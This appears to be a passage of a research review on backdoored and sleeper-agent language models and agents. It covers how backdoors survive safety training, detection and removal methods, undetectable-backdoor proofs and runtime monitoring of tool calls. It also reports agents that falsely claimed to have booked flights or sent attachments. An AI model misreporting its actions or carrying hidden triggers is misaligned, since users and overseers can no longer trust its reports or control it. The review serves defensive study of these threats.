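*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, reports that none of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Under reinforcement learning, backdoors persisted more in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning.

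Some of the models also had a scratchpad, a hidden space for reasoning before they answered. According to *AI sleeper agents*, an independent explainer, when the trigger was absent some wrote there that they were still in training and should pretend to have the harmless goal their developers wanted. But Hubinger and colleagues had included this kind of reasoning in the training examples, so the models didn't invent the plan themselves.

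In another version, the researchers used such reasoning to produce the training answers but deleted it before training the models. These models kept their backdoors better than models trained without any hidden reasoning, so the reasoning seemed to have an effect even when the models no longer wrote it out.

### What adversarial training changed

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, even though it might seem the most promising of the three because it looks for the bad behaviour.

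Suppose the email assistant hides deadline notices from one supplier and sometimes also hides notices from suppliers with similar names. A tester finds some of the notices hidden by mistake and trains the assistant to report them. The assistant could learn never to hide a notice, or it could learn to tell the names apart. In the second case, it will pass every test the tester has thought of and still hide the original supplier's notices.

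*SilentCall*'s agents made a few malicious calls on ordinary requests, which a careful tester could notice. Adversarial training can remove these clues while leaving the attack intact, which would make the backdoor harder to find. If the search for triggers found the real one, the training could correct the behaviour directly, so the result depends heavily on how good the search is.

### Why training can miss a backdoor

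Training corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs it samples. If a share *p* of those inputs contains the trigger, the average correction to the weights at each step is:

g = (1 − p) × g_clean + p × g_trigger

Here g_clean and g_trigger are the average corrections from inputs without and with the trigger. When *p* is zero, the second term disappears. The first term is also small, because a backdoored model already behaves well on clean inputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* probably survived because of this lack of correction.

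A safety training set can miss a rare trigger, such as the supplier's name, just as a set of random tests can. Even including the name may do little to remove an agent's backdoor. The training must also penalise the agent's actions, and a reward based only on the final response would not penalise a hidden tool call.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. The same weights produce the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, so training on clean inputs can also change what the model does when the trigger appears. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment, and results vary widely.

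### A replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the hostile-phrase experiment on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers made five backdoored models, all of which gave the hostile reply every time the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate.

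| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Answers produced with hidden reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No hidden reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Hidden reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Answers produced with hidden reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
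| Llama 8B | No hidden reasoning | Still there | Still there |

(An optimiser is the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the weights.)

The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the hostile reply. This would fit the formula, because a helpful model has to change little to give helpful answers but a lot to answer every question like a pirate.

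When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without deleting it from the weights. Few companies want an assistant that talks like a pirate, and the obvious fix, training it to talk normally, would also restore the backdoor. In some training runs on ordinary answers, the hostile replies disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

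The researchers could check whether the backdoor remained because they knew the trigger and could test it at any point. A model owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether training has removed a backdoor, suppressed it for now, or done nothing.

The outcome also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Pirate training at the higher of two rates stopped the 70B models' hostile replies in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The higher rate also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the researchers expect more training to restore most of what was lost. In the 8B model whose backdoor survived everything, an even higher rate cut the hostile replies to about half, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

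### Where the replication disagrees with the original

Hidden reasoning made backdoors more persistent in *Sleeper Agents* but less persistent in the Llama models. The original training sets may also have differed in how often they repeated the hostile phrase, and that difference alone could explain the conflicting results.

The effect of model size is also unclear. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but in the replication the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller Llama model. Both results could be right, because the original comparison used reinforcement learning and the replication used supervised fine-tuning.

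The replication didn't test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it doesn't address two of the three original findings. It also started from models that had already had safety training, while Hubinger and colleagues started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The replicators do not claim that *Sleeper Agents* is wrong, but they predict that pirate training would also have stopped its backdoors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without access to the models.

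### Backdoors that did disappear

The same researchers trained three sleeper agents that other people had built on ordinary helpful answers, which removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models. One was an open reconstruction by Price and colleagues, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as a version of Llama-2-7B with the same tag and hostile phrase as the original. Another was an 8-billion-parameter model from Cadenza Labs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses that model as its test case and calls it a validated implementation. The model reproduces the original's behaviour, but apparently not its persistence through safety training.

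Backdoors planted with a modest amount of fine-tuning often seem easy to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three groups of such attacks and concludes that simple realignment, a further round of safety training, can eliminate them. It also describes an explanation by Cao and colleagues, who examined the models' internal activity. When the trigger was short, the harmful request still dominated that activity, so safety training on similar requests also overwrote the backdoor. Backdoors lasted longer when the trigger dominated.

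In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted backdoors during supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples (about 90) was enough for more than 90% of attacks to succeed. They then took models with backdoors planted at a lower poisoning level and trained them on clean data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Afterwards, answers with and without the trigger received similar scores. The paper uses the word "deactivates" for this effect, which is sensible given what happened to the pirate models.

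Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in three different ways, then continued training the models on clean text. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, but how quickly they weakened over at least 1,700 more steps depended on how they had been planted. One weakened quickly but later worked better than another that had initially held up better, so a short test could have ranked them wrongly. With only three cases to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

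The amount of training behind each backdoor may explain part of the difference. Four of the five Llama backdoors came from more than 100 million tokens of training, and the replicators found that longer training generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove. But the one backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it came from only 37 million tokens, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

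### Backdoors that make agents act

Most of these studies concern what a model writes, but in *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from agents that managed servers and shopped online. They trained the compromised agents on clean examples of the same tasks, making up 30% of the original data. In one version they trained only the layers the attacker had altered, and in the other they assumed the defender didn't know which layers these were.

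| Task | Defender knows the altered layers? | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server management | Yes | 98.3% | 100% |
| Server management | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Shopping | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Shopping | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

These are averages over three models. The lowest result for any single model was 90%, down from 95%. The server results for single models are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small test set, so that drop may come from a single request.

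*BadAgent* is a weaker test of removal than *Sleeper Agents* because its clean examples showed the agent how to do its job, and the training didn't reward honesty or include a search for bad behaviour. The result is most relevant to customers who download a model and adapt it with their own data, who shouldn't expect the adaptation to remove a backdoor.

In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues used adapters both to plant the backdoors and to try to remove them. One of the three sleeper agents that lost its backdoor also used an adapter, so adapters alone don't explain why the backdoors in *BadAgent* survived.

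In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the finished agent run a harmful command when its trigger appeared.

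| Model size | Success with a trigger found in ordinary work | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later training stages had almost no effect on the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Success had been low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor began to work once the clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

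A success here means that the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries at the same request. An average rate of about 8% per try could produce the 92.7% success rate, so the agent may have behaved properly most of the time. Even that rate would be serious for a widely used agent, and it would make the backdoor harder to confirm, since someone who repeated a suspicious request once or twice might see nothing wrong.

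All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, so the larger models did not have more chances to learn the behaviour. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. This agrees with the *Sleeper Agents* result for reinforcement learning, but 4 billion parameters is small, and the pattern may change in much larger models. Also, none of the later training involved searching for bad behaviour.

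For an owner, then, further training is worth trying only to reduce the risk. Reese and colleagues likewise report that trying to remove a backdoor could reduce the threat, but that defenders could not be certain a model was clean.

### Planted backdoors as stand-ins for deception

*Sleeper Agents* provides direct evidence on the first of the two questions. The researchers applied safety training to models with planted backdoors, and the backdoors remained. This one case refutes the idea that standard safety training always removes backdoors, and later cases of successful removal don't change that.

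The study bears on the second question only by analogy. It can suggest what would happen to a deceptive model if one existed, but it can't show how likely a model is to become deceptive. The analogy also assumes that deception nobody planted would respond to training in the same way as planted deception. Researchers call models with planted deception model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Several objections concern how well these models represent ones whose deception nobody planted.

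One objection to the study is that the researchers deliberately planted the behaviour, including the reasoning about pretending to be harmless. Defenders can reply that the study asked only whether such behaviour would last, and that it lasted surprisingly well. I think this reply works, but it doesn't account for timing. Hubinger and colleagues finished planting the backdoor before safety training began, whereas a model that came to deceive by itself might do so during safety training. The training might then stop the deception from developing, or it might remove every version except one that is good at avoiding correction.

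Some evidence suggests that the order of training matters. *The model organism lottery* (July 2026) compares behaviours that researchers added after a model's other training with behaviours they mixed into that training. The mixed-in behaviours were often harder to detect from the model's internal activity. The study didn't measure how hard they were to remove, but it suggests that a behaviour added at the end can be an unrepresentative example.

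Another objection is that the triggers were artificial. A deployment tag is either in the prompt or not, whereas a model that deceives on its own would have to work out from uncertain clues whether it was still in training. It would sometimes be wrong, and each mistake would give the training something to correct. This objection has little force for a planted backdoor, because an attacker can choose a clear trigger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the trigger that occurs in ordinary work also lasted far better than the artificial one. But that trigger was still a piece of text, and recognising it takes much less judgement than working out whether one is being trained.

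In the replication on Llama models, whether a backdoor survived safety training depended on the optimiser, the model and how the training answers were written, and the effects were sometimes the opposite of those in the original study. This is probably the most serious problem for applying the results to naturally deceptive models, because nobody can say with confidence which of these conditions such a model would resemble. Attackers can exploit the variation by trying several ways of planting a backdoor, testing each against common kinds of safety training, and publishing the model whose backdoor survives.

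Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that none of the model organisms it tested performed close to its original model across a full set of tests, although most did well on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. One, trained to defer to users, formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. Several repeated parts of their training text during unrelated tasks. A damaged model might lose its planted behaviour more easily than an undamaged one, or might keep it for reasons unrelated to deception.

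These problems also affect research on removal. If a new technique eliminates the backdoor from a model organism, the technique may be good or the backdoor may have been weak. Researchers can begin to tell which by training a copy of the same model further on something simple, such as the pirate answers, and checking whether the backdoor survives. They should also keep testing the trigger after more training, since a backdoor that has stopped working may only be suppressed.

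## Finding a backdoor before a model is deployed

Further training may not remove a backdoor, so a model's owner should try to find it before deployment. Ideally, a detection method would show whether a model has a backdoor without requiring knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

Ordinary security software can do only part of the checking a model needs before deployment. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware in its files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners miss backdoors in the weights because they look for malicious code, and these backdoors contain none.

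### Detection, trigger recovery and removal

Detection assesses whether a model has a backdoor, usually by giving it a score. Trigger recovery produces an input that sets off the backdoor, so anyone can check the result by running the model. Removal changes the model so that the trigger no longer works. A defender may manage one without the others. For example, a statistical test can flag a model without revealing anything about its trigger.

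Reese and colleagues measure removal with a score called fidelity, where ASR is the attack success rate and MMLU is the model's score on a general knowledge test:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

A score of 1 means the backdoor is gone and the model has lost no knowledge. The best reported score for language models is 0.52. A method that prevented 58% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and kept 90% of the model's MMLU score would score about the same.

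Detection methods differ in the access they need:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | The weights and, usually, a guess at the harmful output | A candidate trigger |
| Searching for the harmful output | The probabilities the model gives to each next token | A suspicious output |
| Comparing weights | The weights, plus similar models known to be clean or backdoored | A score for the model |
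| Reading activations | The model's internal activity and labelled examples | A warning about a particular input |
| Drawing out training data | The model files | Candidate triggers |

A customer who uses a model through a company's online service normally sees only the model's replies, so they have to rely on the company to run most of these tests.

### Searching for a trigger or its output

Researchers call the search for a trigger "trigger inversion" because it works backwards from the bad behaviour. The tester chooses a suspected output y* and looks for the addition t that makes the model produce it on as many ordinary inputs as possible:

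t* = the t that minimises the average of ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y*)

To search for a backdoor in an image classifier, a tester can start with a random patch, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and adjust the patch repeatedly. The only possible outputs are the classifier's labels, so *Neural Cleanse* (2019) repeats this search for every label and compares the patches. If a tiny patch is enough to make the model classify every picture as a speed-limit sign, the model probably has a backdoor.

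This is much harder with a language model. Text is made of separate tokens, so the tester cannot adjust a word slightly as they could a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The tester doesn't know the harmful output either, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible outputs increases exponentially with their length. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), a search for both the trigger and the output tends to swing back and forth without settling on an answer.

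BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for a backdoor's output rather than its trigger. It relies on the idea that a backdoored model, given a normal prompt and the first token of the harmful output, will tend to complete the rest. BAIT tries possible first tokens and flags the model if one of them leads to an unusually predictable continuation. This works only if the backdoor always produces the same text, so BAIT might miss a backdoor that makes an agent upload a different file each time.

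### Comparing weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model. The tester collects similar models, some clean and some backdoored, and calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and how widely the weights vary. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to separate the two groups, and apply it to the suspect model.

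If the suspect model is an altered copy of a known one, the tester can also subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues found that this makes detection much easier. The tester must know which model was altered and have a trustworthy copy of it.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists ways to catch *SilentCall*'s backdoored agents, including auditing the weights and sampling the agent's output at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Sampling this way may draw out a malicious call that the agent would rarely make in normal use.

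### Reading internal activations

A linear probe turns the model's internal activity into a single number:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. A high score means the activations resemble those from examples labelled as bad.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models, using pairs of general statements such as opposite answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes could then detect when a model was about to misbehave. Matsuoka gives their AUC as above 99%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%.

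This early result was encouraging, but it doesn't solve the problem of inspecting a model before deployment. The probe reacts when the trigger is present, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never include it in a test. The Anthropic researchers also warned that the signal might be so clear because of how they planted the backdoors.

Reese and colleagues report a similar test on language models with planted trigger phrases. The probes had an average AUC of 0.935 with the best layer for each backdoor. The AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the harmful response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. The researchers knew the triggers and chose the best layer afterwards, so a real tester would probably do worse.

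A probe may also detect the trigger without showing how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but turning off such a feature did not necessarily stop the language switch. A defender who finds one may therefore be able to detect the backdoor but not disable it.

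### The TrojAI test rounds

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI, a programme to develop and compare methods for detecting backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run the tests, and Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

For each round, the testers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. They published some of the models, labelled to show which had backdoors, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor.

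Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, from small malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Early rounds provided many labelled examples. Some later ones provided only one clean and one backdoored model, which is closer to what a real buyer might have.

Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models. These are one team's results:

| Type of model | AUC |
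|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Game-playing and navigation agents, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

The team also found that detection was less accurate for larger models, probably because a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes in a large model. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for the larger models in later rounds, although it needs much more computing power.

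Results for language models depended heavily on how strong the backdoor was. In one round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on 12 secret models. These backdoors were unusually easy to find because the testers had trained fixed phrases into the models so strongly that a model given the first word of a trigger would often produce the rest.

The researchers then tried the same four detectors on backdoors that worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. The exact figures are uncertain because this second test included only 12 backdoored models. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made much less difference, typically lowering AUC by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are a realistic threat because an attacker whose model has thousands of users may not need the trigger to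 work every time.

Some models also had "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Attackers can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor, so a detector that flags one has found a real fault, though not evidence of sabotage.

Reese and colleagues conclude that older detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores were for short, fixed trigger phrases in fairly small models, so they don't contradict this conclusion.

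They expect agents to be even harder, and describe a proof of concept in which a backdoored agent acted only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. Searching for a trigger phrase would not reveal this backdoor, because it has none. None of the TrojAI rounds tested language model agents that use tools, so this part of the report reviews other people's research.

### Drawing out memorised training data

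*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for triggers without having to test every possible one. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner can then search this text instead of the whole vocabulary.

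It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the results, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It tests each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
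4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over several ordinary prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence]

The first term is low when the model attends little to the candidate x while processing the rest of the prompt, which suggests that it processes x separately. The second is low when x makes the output more predictable. The third is low when x makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term contributes.

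Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeated the hostile phrase from *Sleeper Agents* when a deployment tag appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In some of the smallest models, a single token from the deployment tag set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

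They compared the scanner with BAIT and another method, ICLScan, on four families of models. Their scanner detected 67% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the family. BAIT detected 43% to 92% in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth, while ICLScan detected 0% to 67%. The researchers ran the other methods themselves, on models they had mostly built for the study, so an independent comparison might give different results.

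These models also suited a method that relies on memorisation, because half of the training examples in the hostile-phrase task contained the same trigger at the start of the prompt. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned examples among many clean ones might reproduce the poisoned ones less often. The last step also used scores designed for repeated phrases and insecure code, so testers would need a score that examines tool calls to find an agent that makes hidden tool calls.

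*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether memorised text could reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. The researchers used simpler sampling than the Microsoft scanner, so this is not a full test of the scanner, but the result suggests that memorised text is much less useful when the trigger is a topic or a tone.

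### Audits for hidden objectives

A planted objective can also affect many of a model's answers without needing a particular trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

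Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated investigator, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Missing the objective 58% of the time is still a high failure rate for a security check, though an automated audit is easy to repeat.

Both exercises used a model with a planted objective, so they don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably be harder to find, because most of the model's answers would contain no evidence of it.

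### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. A company that scans 100,000 models would get these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
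| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about one in 22. The detector is still useful, because a model that passes has about a one in 20,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 1,000 before the scan. But a company that rejected every flagged model would discard almost 2,000 models without backdoors.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it also had the same error rates, about 69% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But both detectors might mistake a natural trojan for a backdoor.

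Recovering the trigger helps more, because the company can then check directly whether the alarm is correct. If adding a short, meaningless string to any request makes the model write insecure code, the company has good reason to reject the model, whatever the detector's false alarm rate.

Published tests are too small to establish the low false alarm rates that large-scale scanning needs. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

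### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors cannot solve the problem completely. They consider a dishonest firm that trains a classifier for a customer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The firm adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier h:

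- If the input x contains a valid signature, the model gives the output the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, it gives h(x).

A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two models. The proof works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. But a customer who can examine the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. To train such a network, a developer chooses a set of features at random and then adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest firm uses a secret key to draw the features from a slightly different distribution. To detect this, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

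These results show that some backdoors can be undetectable, but not that all of them are. The second proof also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. The attackers in *BadAgent* and *SilentCall* trained a model on poisoned examples. No proof shows that this hides the backdoor, and it often leaves traces such as memorised triggers. The Microsoft scanner's results are direct evidence that some backdoors made this way can be detected.

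The proofs rule out a general guarantee. Passing every known test shows only that a model probably lacks the kinds of backdoor those tests can find. Reese and colleagues cite the proofs as a reason to study removal, since a defender might be able to weaken a backdoor without first detecting it.

### Records of where a model came from

Provenance records can help when inspection fails. They state where the training data came from, who trained the model, and what anyone changed afterwards. A publisher can also release a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole model file. A customer can recalculate the hash after downloading the file, and the two codes will not match if someone has altered even one weight.

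Training data needs similar records. Reese and colleagues describe how large public datasets often consist of web addresses, and some of the domains later expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the original material, and developers who then download the dataset will get the new version. A hash recorded when the dataset was put together would reveal the change, but it would not show whether the original material was safe.

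Provenance also makes other checks more useful. A customer who knows which model a copy came from can compare the two sets of weights. Records can change how seriously an owner should take an alarm. If one in 50 models from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, about half of the detector's alarms on those models would be correct, compared with one in 22 in the worked example. If someone discovers a backdoor later, they can use the records to find every model built from the same weights or data.

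A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it does not protect against a dishonest publisher. Even a complete record of the data and training code would not reveal a backdoor planted with Goldwasser and colleagues' second method, because the firm training the model tampers only with the random choices made during training. The customer would also need to know that the firm could not control those choices.

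Neither a clean scan nor a good record covers malicious rules that an agent acquires through its memory after deployment.

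## Revealing hidden actions while an agent runs

A scan before deployment can't detect a rule that the agent picks up later, and it may miss one already in the weights. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations also filter what a model receives and monitor its behaviour continuously while it is in use. Tool calls are the most useful thing to monitor in an agent.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

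Asking the agent what it did is the simplest check, but the injected instruction or backdoor that changed its actions may also make its answer wrong, because the same model produces both.

Agents also misreport their actions when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book flights. It clicked through the booking pages without checking what they displayed, added two "confirmed" flights to the user's calendar, and told the user the booking was complete. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the staff handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. The paper concludes that testers should judge a run by what the tools returned and what the agent produced.

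Most agents' reports are incomplete, so an incomplete report isn't a warning sign. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model reconstruct agents' logs from their final reports, the model recovered only about a fifth of the logged actions, even though it only had to name broad types of action. The reports were about as incomplete in sessions that went well as in those that a person later had to correct.

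### A record the agent does not write

An agent's tool calls pass through ordinary software, which can record each call as it runs. The model doesn't write this record, so it can't remove a call from it by changing its answer. Many products already keep such a log, but they show it as a long history that few people read. A product could instead pick out the calls that changed something and show them next to the agent's answer.

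In the email example, the user asked the assistant to check for urgent messages. The record and the summary would compare like this:

| Entry in the record | Did it change anything? | Does the summary mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the unread messages | No | Yes, indirectly |
| Marked one message, "Contract deadline", as read | Yes | No |

The user would see one line stating that the assistant had marked "Contract deadline" as read, which they hadn't asked it to do. The line would also show them the subject of the message missing from the summary, so they could still meet the deadline. It would look the same whether the marketing email or a backdoor had caused the action.

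A display could show only irreversible actions, such as deleting a whole folder. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, few enough for a user to review easily. But this display would omit marking an email as read, which is reversible. Displaying every change would include it but make the list longer.

A better display may not be enough for people to notice hidden actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe earlier user studies in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors increased users' confidence more than their accuracy.

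Software could compare the report with the record, but this is also difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, the model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person found unsupported. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. For the email example, a plain list of changes would be more reliable than a model's judgment of the summary's honesty.

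### What the record contains and who keeps it

A record can include every action but give too little detail about each. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring both how many of the relevant actions appear in the record (action coverage rate) and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened (record fidelity). A log entry that reads only "one message updated" covers the action in the email example, but the user couldn't tell from it whether the message was a newsletter or the one with the contract deadline.

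The record should also show who authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But as the study points out, knowing that an agent called a service does not tell us who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

The software that keeps the record may be compromised. An agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to alter a log stored there. In the postmark-mcp case, the agent's own record would have shown an ordinary email, because the tool's code added the hidden recipient afterwards. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that a record from the agent's own software can't be trusted, because the code that misbehaves may also write the record. It proposes that the service receiving each request sign a receipt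 that neither the agent nor the company running it could forge.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails, but an independent gateway that handles the outgoing mail recorded four. An auditor can't tell from the agent's log alone whether the agent sent only authorised emails, because the log would be the same either way. With the gateway's record and a complete list of permissions, the auditor can show that the fourth email was unauthorised.

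Banks and mail providers already keep records like these, but checking an agent that uses ten services would require records from all ten. Someone would also have to compare these outside records with the agent's answer to find omissions or false statements in it.

### Checking each action against the user's request

A record reveals an action after it has happened. To prevent harm, software has to judge the action before carrying it out.

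One way to reveal hidden actions is to list the changes that a task permits and flag any others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents this way. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint, and the only permitted change is a reply to that email. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a related support ticket, which nobody had asked for. A check that looked only for the reply would have passed them. No attacker was involved, and some users would welcome the comment, so flagging every unlisted change will also catch benign actions.

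The researchers wrote the list of permitted changes for each test task. Real users don't supply one, so a product must infer the permitted changes from their request. Task Shield, introduced in *The Task Shield* (2024), uses a language model to identify the user's goals and judge whether each proposed tool call contributes to them. It was one of the two most effective defences in Lee and colleagues' tests. The Task Shield researchers tested it on one benchmark and one family of models, and they acknowledge that it may work less well with a weaker model and that an attacker could adapt to it.

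*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the judging model more information about each high-risk call: the user's request, which tool supplied each value in the call, and an extract from that tool's output. It also includes material the agent retrieved but didn't cite, because an agent may follow an instruction it has read and then attribute the result to the user.

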